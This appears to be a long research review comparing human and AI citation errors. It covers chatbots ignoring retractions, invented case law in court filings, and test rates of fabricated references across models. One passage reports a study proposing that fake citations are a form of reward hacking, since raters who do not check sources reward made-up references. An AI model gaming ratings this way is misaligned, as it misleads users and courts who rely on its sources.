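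In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or otherwise disputed papers that had attracted wide attention online, and asked it to rate the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers received an average rating of at least "internationally excellent". They also turned 61 retracted papers into simple claims and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. The model was more careful about Covid-19, but it always endorsed a claim about the earliest species of cheetah, although the fossil behind it was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

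Quality ratings test only indirectly whether a model can identify retracted papers, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models directly, without web access. They wrongly described 82–88% of 161 well-known retracted papers as not retracted. The prompt probably made the models look worse than they were, because it told them to answer from the title and abstract, and many correctly replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. The models wrongly labeled only about 0.1% of non-retracted papers as retracted, but when they did, they sometimes invented an entire retraction notice.

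Chatbots gave many more false alarms when the papers' authors had similar names. Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on 132 references, including 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. The rest were by other people called J. Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes as retracted. This suggests that they partly judged papers by the author's name.

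Such a checker would be useless on an ordinary reference list. If one reference in 2,200 is to retracted work, 100,000 references contain about 46. A chatbot that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rest would produce 23 correct warnings and about 4,500 false ones. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for authors who don't share a name with Boldt, but even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false warnings.

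### What tools with search cite

A tool that can search may find a retraction notice, but the tools tested in 2025 often missed it. MIT Technology Review took 21 retracted papers on medical imaging from an earlier study by Weikuan Gu's team and asked four research tools questions based on them. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on ten of the most cited retracted papers and five recent ones. They asked each tool for an overview of each paper's topic and a list of relevant articles, and recorded whether it included the retracted paper without a warning.

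| Tool | MIT Technology Review: retracted papers cited, of 21 | Labenbacher and colleagues: retracted papers included without warning, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 in June, 5 in August | 6 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | not tested |
| Perplexity | 11 | 6 |
| Elicit | 5 | not tested |
| SciSpace | not tested | 8 |
| ScienceOS | not tested | 6 |
| Claude | not tested | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 | not tested | 3 each |
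| Gemini | not tested | 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | not tested | 2 |

None of the four tools in the June test noted a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers and Retraction Watch to its search engine, and the number of retracted papers it cited fell from 18 to 5. This was an uncontrolled test on 21 papers, but it suggests that much of the problem lay in the database the tool searched.

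Labenbacher and colleagues also asked the tools to summarize each retracted paper and state whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. The three specialist research tools, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. With so few papers, small differences between tools mean little. A tool may also have omitted a retracted paper only because it never found it, which would count as a success.

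Reports on Gu's original study disagree. According to MIT Technology Review, GPT-4o cited retracted papers in five of 21 cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues write that ChatGPT used retracted work without acknowledgment in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, found that Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and several general "deep research" tools could flag a well-publicized retracted paper. He also considers PDFs that users upload a blind spot. Like an author's old saved copy, an uploaded PDF may not show that the paper has since been retracted. The tests in the table predate the models of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how current tools perform.

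### A fair comparison

The human and AI figures measure different things. The 0.5% figure is a share of all biomedical papers, most of whose authors had no retracted paper to avoid. The AI tests started from retracted papers and counted how many the tools cited. The closest comparison is the share of citations to retracted work that carry no warning, which is about 95% for scholars and was all 51 citations in MIT Technology Review's June test. That comparison leaves out everyone who noticed a retraction and dropped the paper.

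A fair experiment would give researchers and AI tools the same topics, databases and time, and ask them to write short reviews with references. Ordinary topics would not work. At one retracted reference in 2,200, it would take 55 reviews of 40 references each to expect a single case. The organizers would have to choose topics with a relevant retracted paper and pair each one with a sound paper of similar age, subject and prominence. Raters who did not know who wrote each review would then calculate

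share of retracted papers cited without warning / share of matched sound papers cited.

If a tool cited 6 of 20 retracted papers without warning and 15 of 20 sound ones, the result would be 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. Dividing by the share of sound papers cited keeps a tool that finds few papers from appearing careful. Based on the citation data, a rough guess at the human value two years after retraction is 0.47 × 0.95 ≈ 0.45. The guess is rough because the two numbers come from different samples. Labenbacher and colleagues later added sound papers as a control, and the tools found them in up to 90% of cases, but by then they were using newer versions of the tools.

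### Looking up a retraction

A program can check whether a paper is retracted without understanding the paper, so an assistant has less excuse for this error than for misreading a source. The main public record is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref distributes. At the end of October 2026 it covered 62,735 retracted papers, by Mohasel Arjomandi's count. PubMed marked as retracted another 3,205 papers that the database lacked, and three-quarters of those had notices from 2024 or later. PubMed in turn flagged only 88.8% of the Retraction Watch papers that it indexes. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that he avoids calling the database comprehensive, because people have to compile an accurate one by hand.

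OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. However, Gracia drew the sample from Retraction Watch and included only papers retracted at least two years earlier, so the test would not reveal retractions missing from both databases or delays in recording new ones. An assistant should therefore check more than one database, and do so again just before the author submits the paper.

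Models can probably use a retraction warning when they are given one. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from European Union law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When dates and labels identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. Retraction notices are a different kind of document, but they are labelled just as explicitly.

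Looking up retractions covers only the papers on the reference list. If an assistant cites one of the 847 systematic reviews in the VITALITY study, the review may have no retraction notice even though its result depends on a retracted trial. The assistant would also have to check the studies included in the review to find this out.

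## Citation errors in legal briefs, with and without AI

By November 2026, courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). This number does not show whether lawyers cite less accurately with AI than without it. There is little evidence on how accurately lawyers cited before generative AI, mainly slips that researchers found by accident, an invented citation from 2009 and complaints about altered quotations. None of it gives an error rate to compare with the 17% for quotations in medical journals.

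### Slips in briefs from before ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested citation checkers on excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, because they needed text that no language model had touched. They inserted errors into half of the excerpts and assumed that all the other citations were correct. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, flagged passages that the researchers had not altered, and when they checked these apparent false alarms, they found 17 mistakes in 13 cases by the lawyers who wrote the briefs.

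Most of the mistakes are trivial. Seven are misspelled names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, two are wrong page numbers, and three are wrong volume numbers. For example, a brief in *Abbey v. United States* cited volume 216 of the federal appellate reports for a case in volume 276. The other five are altered quotations. In a blog post about the work, Liu and colleagues cite a brief in *Loveridge v. Hall* that had "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the original had "jurisdiction of all".

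The biggest change in wording is in a brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, which has "so theoretical and broad" where the Supreme Court wrote "so abstract and sweeping". Liu and colleagues list this as the lawyers' own error, but it looks very much like the synonym swaps the researchers inserted elsewhere, so it may be one they failed to record.

The 17 mistakes support only a rough estimate of the error rate. The excerpts contained roughly 3,350 citations that the researchers had left alone, so the rate would be about one mistake in 200 citations. But the researchers ran their tests on only 30% of the excerpts, and if all 17 mistakes came from that part, the rate would be about one in 60. Both figures are probably too low, because nobody checked the citations that GPT-5 did not flag.

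Liu and colleagues also reviewed only the flags for nonexistent cases, mismatched names and misquotes. They did not review the flags for real cases that fail to support the lawyer's claim. Such citations are the legal counterpart of major quotation errors, which make up 8% of quotations in medicine, and the 17 slips can't be used to estimate how common they are in briefs. The sample also favors careful lawyers, because the researchers chose appeals courts where they expected good citations.

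Another 22 passages were too doubtful to count as mistakes. In three of them, the researchers could not find the cited case but were not confident that it didn't exist. One brief cited "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)". The first series of the *Federal Supplement*, which reports decisions of federal trial courts, ended in 1998, so the lawyer probably left out the "2d" that marks the second series. Another citation had "S.E.2" instead of "S.E.2d". An automated checker could have mistaken either one for a fabricated citation.

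Even before generative AI, lawyers sometimes cited cases that did not exist. Liu and colleagues point to a December 2009 document filed in *Gonzalez-Ayala v. United States*, a federal case in Puerto Rico, that discussed a made-up citation. Their impression that such citations were rare is probably right, but it is based on the ones people noticed. Before 2023, judges had less reason to suspect that a case with an ordinary name and number was made up.

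### Quotations altered on purpose

Lawyers also deliberately change quotations in ways their profession partly accepts. Traditionally, an American lawyer marks each change, with brackets around an altered word and an ellipsis for an omission, and names any older case quoted inside the quotation. In 2017 Jack Metzler, a lawyer in Washington, proposed replacing all these marks with "(cleaned up)" at the end. Alsbrook (2025) argues in *Strong Democracies Need Reliable Citations* that this makes quotations unreliable because readers cannot tell which words the writer changed.

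Metzler's own example is a sentence about persecution "at the hands of [a petitioner's] own government". The cleaned-up version drops the brackets, so the reader can't tell that the quoted court had substituted those words. The change is harmless there, but in a 2021 case the federal appeals court in Atlanta criticized a party for using "(cleaned up)" on a quotation that left out relevant text. The District of Columbia's Court of Appeals tells writers not to use the label to get around the normal citation rules. Other judges like it, and Alsbrook found more than 30 uses in a single opinion from Utah's Court of Appeals.

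An auditor who compared each quotation with its source word by word would count all of these as misquotes, even though the writers disclosed their changes. An auditor who accepted the label would miss the quotation that the Atlanta court criticized. Any human baseline for misquotes in law therefore depends on how auditors treat disclosed changes.

Alsbrook also writes that some lawyers copy citations from other documents without reading the cases, and that some stretch a precedent to help a client, but she doesn't measure how common these habits are. She cites the legal scholar Maggie Gardner, who argues that citations in federal court opinions have become worse even though judges employ more clerks to check them. For law reviews, Alsbrook cites a 2002 study of references to web pages, which found that only 30% of the links still worked after four years. This figure measures whether readers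 can still find a source rather than whether it was cited accurately, because a dead link may once have led to exactly what the author described.

Lawyers can also cite cases that a later court has overruled. They check for this with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each decision. The established citators come only with paid research subscriptions, according to Hicks of the nonprofit Free Law Project, which is building a free one. People without a subscription are therefore likely to make this mistake more often, with or without AI, but this is a guess, since these sources give no human rate for the error.

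### Counts of cases involving AI

The best-known filing with invented cases is the ten-page brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, which cited about half a dozen court decisions made up by ChatGPT. In 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, fined two lawyers $5,000 for relying on them. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line that appeals courts have since quoted to other lawyers.

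Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the database behind the figure of 2,000 decisions. Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a similar tracker for the United Kingdom. In February 2025 Lee knew of two or three British cases. His tracker had 76 entries when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) in early September 2026, and 100 when he published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) in late October.

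*England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. Lee added almost as many entries in eight weeks, but his count covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected and disputed errors, and some of his new entries may concern older decisions. The Bureau also counted problems other than false citations, such as a police officer's request that Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

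| Compiler | Area | What is counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Worldwide | Court decisions involving AI-fabricated material | More than 2,000 by November 2026 |
| Clio | United States | Documented incidents since January 2023 | About 955 |
| Lee | United Kingdom | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations | 100 by October 2026 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | England and Wales | Published cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems | At least 25 in 2026 |

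These totals can't be converted into error rates, because nobody knows how many documents were filed or how many of their writers used AI. Lee's tracker may be growing because more people are using chatbots, because the chatbots are getting worse, or because judges have learned to look for invented cases and mention them in their decisions.

Lee cautions that an entry in his collection does not establish that anyone used AI, acted dishonestly or broke professional rules, and that readers have to distinguish between what a judge found, what somebody admitted and what a court only suspected. He also counts research entries, so 100 entries do not necessarily mean 100 separate judgments.

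### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the recorded cases involve people representing themselves. In Lee's provisional classification, 64 of the 100 British entries involve them, 18 involve lawyers or their teams, and 18 are mixed or unclear. Lawyers account for a much larger share of Charlotin's database, with more than 800 of just over 2,000 decisions, or about 40%. The mix of courts may explain part of the gap. Nearly half of Lee's entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes with public bodies. People often appear in these tribunals without a lawyer.

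Lee warns that his figures do not establish which group makes more errors. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose people without lawyers had filed 80% of the documents in the courts he covers, and lawyers the other 20%. Dividing each group's entries by its share of the documents gives

64 / 80 = 0.8 for people without lawyers, and 18 / 20 = 0.9 for lawyers,

so lawyers would have the slightly higher rate. If people without lawyers had filed only 40% of the documents, the results would be 1.6 and 0.3, and their rate would be more than five times the lawyers'. The same 100 entries fit both conclusions.

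Judges may also be more likely to catch invented cases from people without lawyers than from barristers. Lee begins his article with a judge's remark that submissions from people without lawyers call for "extreme caution" when they refer to earlier cases. If judges look up the cases these litigants cite but trust those cited by barristers, they will find more of the litigants' inventions even if both groups invent cases at the same rate. Litigants without lawyers are also hard to classify, because some have an adviser who writes their documents, and Lee includes lawyers who represent themselves in the same category.

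### A nonexistent case in a prosecutor's file

An invented case can go unnoticed for months, as happened in a dispute over the prosecution of a child in England. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 appeal, *R v J*. The High Court noted in its judgment at the end of October that there was no such case.

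The record was internal, and the boy's lawyers saw it only because he had challenged the decision in court. The service sent it to them on October 7, almost six months after the prosecutor wrote it, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). Without that challenge, nobody outside the service would have had a reason to look up *R v J*, and the incident would not have entered any database.

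The two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge. Rose (2026) explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that they thought it mattered more whether the legal principles in the record were right. The boy's barrister accepted that several of them were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. The court therefore did not consider the law wrong, although the case cited for it was fabricated. This was the CPS's second known incident of this kind, after a lawyer had cited nonexistent authorities in an extradition appeal.

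### Why one in 41,000 is a floor

Clio's rate of one in 41,000 American court cases covers only the fabrications that passed through several filters:

recorded incidents = cases with an invented citation × share that somebody notices × share that a judge or lawyer then describes in public × share that a compiler finds.

If half of the fabrications got through each of the three filters, only one in eight would reach the count, and the true rate would be about one in 5,100. Half is an assumed share, and the real shares could be much lower, because an opponent may settle before reading the brief closely, and a judge may ignore the citation or deal with it orally. Lee told the Guardian that the British total could be just the "tip of the iceberg", since lower courts leave many of their decisions unpublished.

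The denominator lowers the rate further because it includes cases in which no one used AI, as well as cases with no brief that could contain an invented precedent. Many of the 40 million cases end without anyone submitting a legal argument, for example when a person sued over a debt doesn't respond.

The American figure is therefore a minimum for how often cases contain invented citations. It is a slightly less reliable minimum for the damage done by AI, since a few of the recorded incidents may have had other causes. The British total is less reliable still for this purpose because it explicitly includes disputed cases.

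In medicine, the *Lancet* auditors found one affected paper in 277 by searching a whole archive. The legal compilers mostly learn of a fabrication after a judge, clerk or opponent has found it. The difference between one in 277 and one in 41,000 therefore mainly reflects how people searched, and does not show that lawyers check their sources better than doctors do.

### When the lawyer calls it a human error

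Lawyers caught with a false citation often describe it as an ordinary slip, and sometimes it is one. How believable this is depends on the type of error. By Bayes' rule,

odds of AI after seeing the error = odds of AI before × (error rate with AI / error rate without AI).

Suppose one citation in five comes from a chatbot that nobody checked, so the odds that any given citation came from the chatbot are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that 2% of the chatbot's citations are to nonexistent cases, and that the human rate is the same as the rough rate for scholars, one in 4,000 (0.025%). The chatbot's rate is then 2 / 0.025 = 80 times the human rate, so the odds that a citation to a nonexistent case came from AI are 0.25 × 80 = 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

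Now suppose the error is a misquote of a real case, and that chatbots misquote 4% of the time and lawyers 2%. The ratio is only 2, so the odds become 0.5 and the probability that AI was responsible is about 33%. All these inputs are assumptions except the scholars' rate. But the gap between the two results will remain under most reasonable changes to them, because people misquote real cases fairly often and almost never invent one.

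This inference holds only if the case doesn't exist, and a failed search cannot prove that. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, the Free Law Project's collection of American court opinions, for 27,949 citations from their old briefs, and 2,854 (about 10%) returned nothing. Most of the citations that returned nothing used the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases.

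A genuine slip can also be traced to a real case that supports the point. The lawyer in *Abbey* cited the wrong volume, but the case name was right and anyone could find the opinion in volume 276. The prosecutor in the child's case said that by *R v J* she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had attributed to *R v J*. If they were right, her explanation would mean that she had misreported a real case instead of citing a nonexistent one.

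The court did not settle how *R v J* got into the record or mention AI in its judgment. The Crown Prosecution Service blamed legal research on the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understood a search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. If so, the error came from both internet research and AI, and the prosecutor copied the case from the summary without looking for the judgment in *R v J*. She may never have opened a chatbot or thought of herself as using AI.

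It is much harder to call an error a slip when a document contains several invented cases, because a typing mistake can spoil a number but does not produce cases with names, courts and convenient rulings. In *Ayinde*, an English housing dispute, the claimant's lawyers cited five authorities that did not exist and tried to pass them off as "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors". Mr Justice Ritchie rejected this and ordered the lawyers to pay costs, according to ICLR's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*.

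According to *A close reading of the “AI” fake cases judgment* (2025), each citation of those cases named the right court for its form of reference, and the passages read like those in hundreds of other submissions. A reader could not have told from the style that the cases were invented, so the only useful evidence was that nobody could produce the judgments.

A lawyer's denial that AI was used is also weak evidence, because the lawyer may not know. BCLP's *Fake legal authorities AI hallucination or professional negligence* describes a judge who asked a lawyer whether AI had prepared her written argument. The lawyer answered that her office didn't usually do that, but she would have to check with her clerk. She also couldn't supply copies of the cases, though she should have been able to if she had read them before citing them.

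Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024), a federal appeals court dismissed an appeal because the brief cited two nonexistent cases and misdescribed many real ones. The brief claimed that *Hydrick v. Hunter* was about officials taking away a parent's child, but Alsbrook notes that the words "parent" and "child" appear nowhere in that opinion. Because the brief also contained invented cases, most readers would blame AI for the *Hydrick* error. They would probably be right, but lawyers misdescribed cases long before they could use chatbots. In a brief without invented cases, readers would probably blame a careless lawyer for the same error, even if a chatbot had made it.

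Counts of misquotes and misdescribed cases are therefore less reliable evidence about AI than counts of invented cases. Charlotin's database records these types separately, which helps, but many entries list AI use only as implied.

### An audit that would supply the baseline

Part of the missing baseline is already within reach. Liu and colleagues' old briefs contain 27,949 citations, and CourtListener recognized about 90% of them. Somebody with access to Westlaw and Lexis could look up the other 2,854, and a program could check that the names match the numbers. If none turned out to be invented, a standard approximation would put the true rate, with 95% confidence, below

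3 / 27,949, or about one in 9,300.

This would be the first solid piece of a human baseline for nonexistent cases, though only for lawyers in federal appeals courts.

Measuring how often lawyers misreport real cases would take more work, because people with legal training would have to read the opinions. They could draw a random sample of briefs from before November 2022 and pick about ten citations from each. Two reviewers would independently record whether each citation's name, number and page were right, whether any quotation matched, whether the case supported the claim, and whether it was still good law on the filing date. Quotations with disclosed changes would need their own category.

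If 8% of legal citations failed to support the claim they were cited for, as in medicine, about 2,800 independent citations would be enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. Errors in the same brief are not independent, so the reviewers would probably need several thousand. The sample should include trial courts and people without lawyers, who are underrepresented in appeals. State courts hear the vast majority of American cases, but they would be the hardest to cover because no single system collects their filings, as one does for the federal courts.

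The reviewers should then apply the same rules to briefs from 2026, chosen at random rather than because of complaints. Filing dates and lawyers' names could be removed, but citations to recent cases would still reveal the period of some briefs. Comparing the two samples would show how much more or less common each type of error had become since lawyers started using AI. To separate AI users from everyone else, the reviewers would also have to ask the lawyers how they had prepared their briefs, and some would not know or would not say.

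Auditors could also use the newer sample to estimate what share of filings with invented cases the databases miss. If they found 50 such filings and Charlotin had recorded five of them, his database would contain about one in ten, and the known totals could be multiplied by about ten. Finding 50 might require a very large sample, but a program could search first, and people would then check only the citations it failed to match.

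## How often models invent or misuse sources in tests

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). Later tests have found rates from almost zero to 95%. The newest models tested with web search seldom invent references, but they often get the details of real ones wrong or cite pages that do not support the claim.

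### Lists of references on request

In the largest of these tests, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They ran about 332,000 of the references through the program they had used on published papers, and half matched no real title. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest share of invalid references, at 14.2%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 94.9%. The share was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

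Naser asked ten models, mostly small and cheap ones, for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. He counted a reference as real only if it closely matched a database record. Of the 69,557 references, 41.7% failed this check, and the failure rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably too high, because a second model with web search confirmed 71 of 75 references with weaker matches.

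Two models were included in both tests. From the first test to the second, the share of invalid references rose from 14.2% to 28.9% for DeepSeek V3.1 and fell from 45.8% to 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. A model's rate in one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another task, and the ranking of models can also change.

Newer models do not always invent fewer references. In Naser's test, GPT-5 mini invented a far smaller share of its references than GPT-4o mini (45.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a larger share than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes one reason training has not removed the problem: developers train models partly on ratings of their answers, and a made-up citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not look it up. The study compares versions of the same model from successive training stages to see where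 fabrication increases.

Naser also put the same questions to the models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. Naser concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. This is true in a sense, but it doesn't help a researcher who has to ask for them.

### Obscure topics, recent papers and long lists

Models invent more references on subjects that fewer people have written about. In a study that Naser describes, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Another team that Naser reviews found rates above 80% when prompts mentioned lower-income countries. Within computer science, Xu and colleagues found average rates of 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries, the field that studies how people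 store and cite documents.

Models produce invalid references even more often when citing recent papers. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The models' training data contained few papers from 2025, so they had almost no real ones to recall.

An experiment with date limits supports this explanation. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026; not the Zhao team that audited published papers) asked four models 144 research questions without web search and requested five references for each answer. A program matched 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's to real works. When the prompt also required papers from a set period, typically the five years up to 2025, the shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. Fewer than 3% of the references broke the date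 limit, so the models gave the requested years but often made up the papers.

Naser reports the same tendency in all ten models, which did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Only the direction of the difference is usable, because the averages, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to accept. Both are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, which should lie between them.

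The evidence on longer lists is mixed. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the share of matched references rose to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5, a small open model.

In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5 with web search invented no references on heart pacing when the researchers asked for ten at a time. When they asked for 11 to 22, it invented about 17% of the references, mostly on an emerging topic. But the longer requests also excluded reviews and set a latest publication date. A likely explanation for all these results is that models start inventing references when they run out of real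 papers that fit the request, which happens sooner on a narrow or new topic.

### How the definition changes the rate

The same set of references can produce a low or a high error rate. Zhao, Tang and Qian sorted references into existing, fabricated and unresolved, and used the last group for those that partly resembled a real record. With no extra constraints, 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's references were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. A report could put the failure rate at 16% or at 62%. The researchers also checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. Applying the share of fabrications to Claude Sonnet gives

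0.157 + 0.462 × 16/35 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%, if none of the unclear cases were fabrications.

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, show that the measured error rate depends heavily on whether small mistakes count. In February and March 2026, five medical students put 70 questions from orthopedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5, which could search the web, and compared its 2,736 references with PubMed. They classed 7.1% of the references as fabricated, but only 49.3% were correct in every detail, and only 8% of the answers had an entirely correct list. The most common error was a wrong PubMed identifier, in 37.3% of references. The students' definition of fabrication could include real studies that PubMed does not index, so the true share of invented references may be lower.

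It is easier to copy out the details of a known paper than to choose papers to cite, but models with search still do it badly. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. The researchers scored about eight details per reference. If errors were independent, the share of perfect references would have been about

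0.836⁸ ≈ 0.24, or 24%.

The actual share was twice as high because errors clustered. Some citations had the wrong authors, title and venue, as if the model had described another paper, while others had only a small error, such as a wrong page number.

### Models that can search

The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had the three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search turned on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the errors were outright fabrications. That puts the share of all references that were fabricated between

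0.006 × 11.5% ≈ 0.07% and 0.006 × 29.6% ≈ 0.18%,

or between one in 1,450 and one in 560. This is still worse than the rough human rate of one in 4,000, but far closer to it than any rate from models working from memory. If Yesil Science misread the study and 0.6% is a share of the references, the rate would be about one in 170.

In 77% of the errors, the PubMed identifier belonged to a different article. This is a bibliographic error, which sends readers who follow the link to the wrong study but doesn't show whether the intended paper supports the claim. Yesil Science nevertheless describes these cases as real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

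Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in the test by Topaz and colleagues, inventing 21.3% of the references it supplied. This may be partly because it had to find one particular missing reference, while a model writing a review can choose papers it has already found.

Access to a search tool doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues allowed web searches in half their runs and found no consistent improvement. Bernstein and colleagues could not tell how often ChatGPT had searched before answering, and it may often have relied on memory, as the models tested by Rao and Callison-Burch apparently did.

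Rates of invented references vary widely among specialized research agents. In *BizSage* (2026), the builders of a business research agent report finding no invented references among the 894 it produced, compared with five and two for two competing agents. By the usual approximation, the agent's true rate could be as high as 3 / 894, or about one in 300. A test of six systems that write medical research papers found rates from 2.9% to 36.8%, according to a reviewer's summary of Shi, in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*.

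| Test | Models | Web search | References classed as nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | No | 55%; 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models from December 2024 to September 2025 | In half the runs | 14–95% |
| Naser | 10 models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 11–57% |
| Zhao, Tang and Qian | Claude Sonnet; GPT-4o (no extra constraints) | No | 16%; 28% (another 46%; 48% unresolved) |
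| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, August 2025 to January 2026 | Available | 0% in lists of ten, about 17% in longer lists |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, February to March 2026 | Available | 7.1% |
| Yesil Science | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes | about 0.1–0.2% |

The lowest rates come from tests with search, but the tests also differ in topics, models and definitions, so the table can't show how much of the improvement is due to search. Stronger models released since these tests may have even lower rates.

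### Invented cases in legal drafts

Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT with the same 92 prompts. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for the kinds of documents in which courts had found invented cases. The researchers looked up the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, and counted those that matched no real case or gave a real case the wrong name.

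The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a brief with 20 citations would be

1 − 0.9877²⁰ ≈ 22% for GPT-4o and 1 − 0.9343²⁰ ≈ 74% for GPT-5.1.

Liu and colleagues note that newer models cite less famous cases, which are harder to verify. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. But obscurity doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and one of them had the lowest error rate. The researchers also did not count a citation as an error if the case was real but failed to support the claim, so the overall rates of citation error are at least this high.

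In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research tools that search a legal database before they answer. They asked the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
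|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a usable answer. When it did give one, its hallucination rate was close to one half, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were 1.6 times as long as those from Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error, but they contained hallucinations twice as often.

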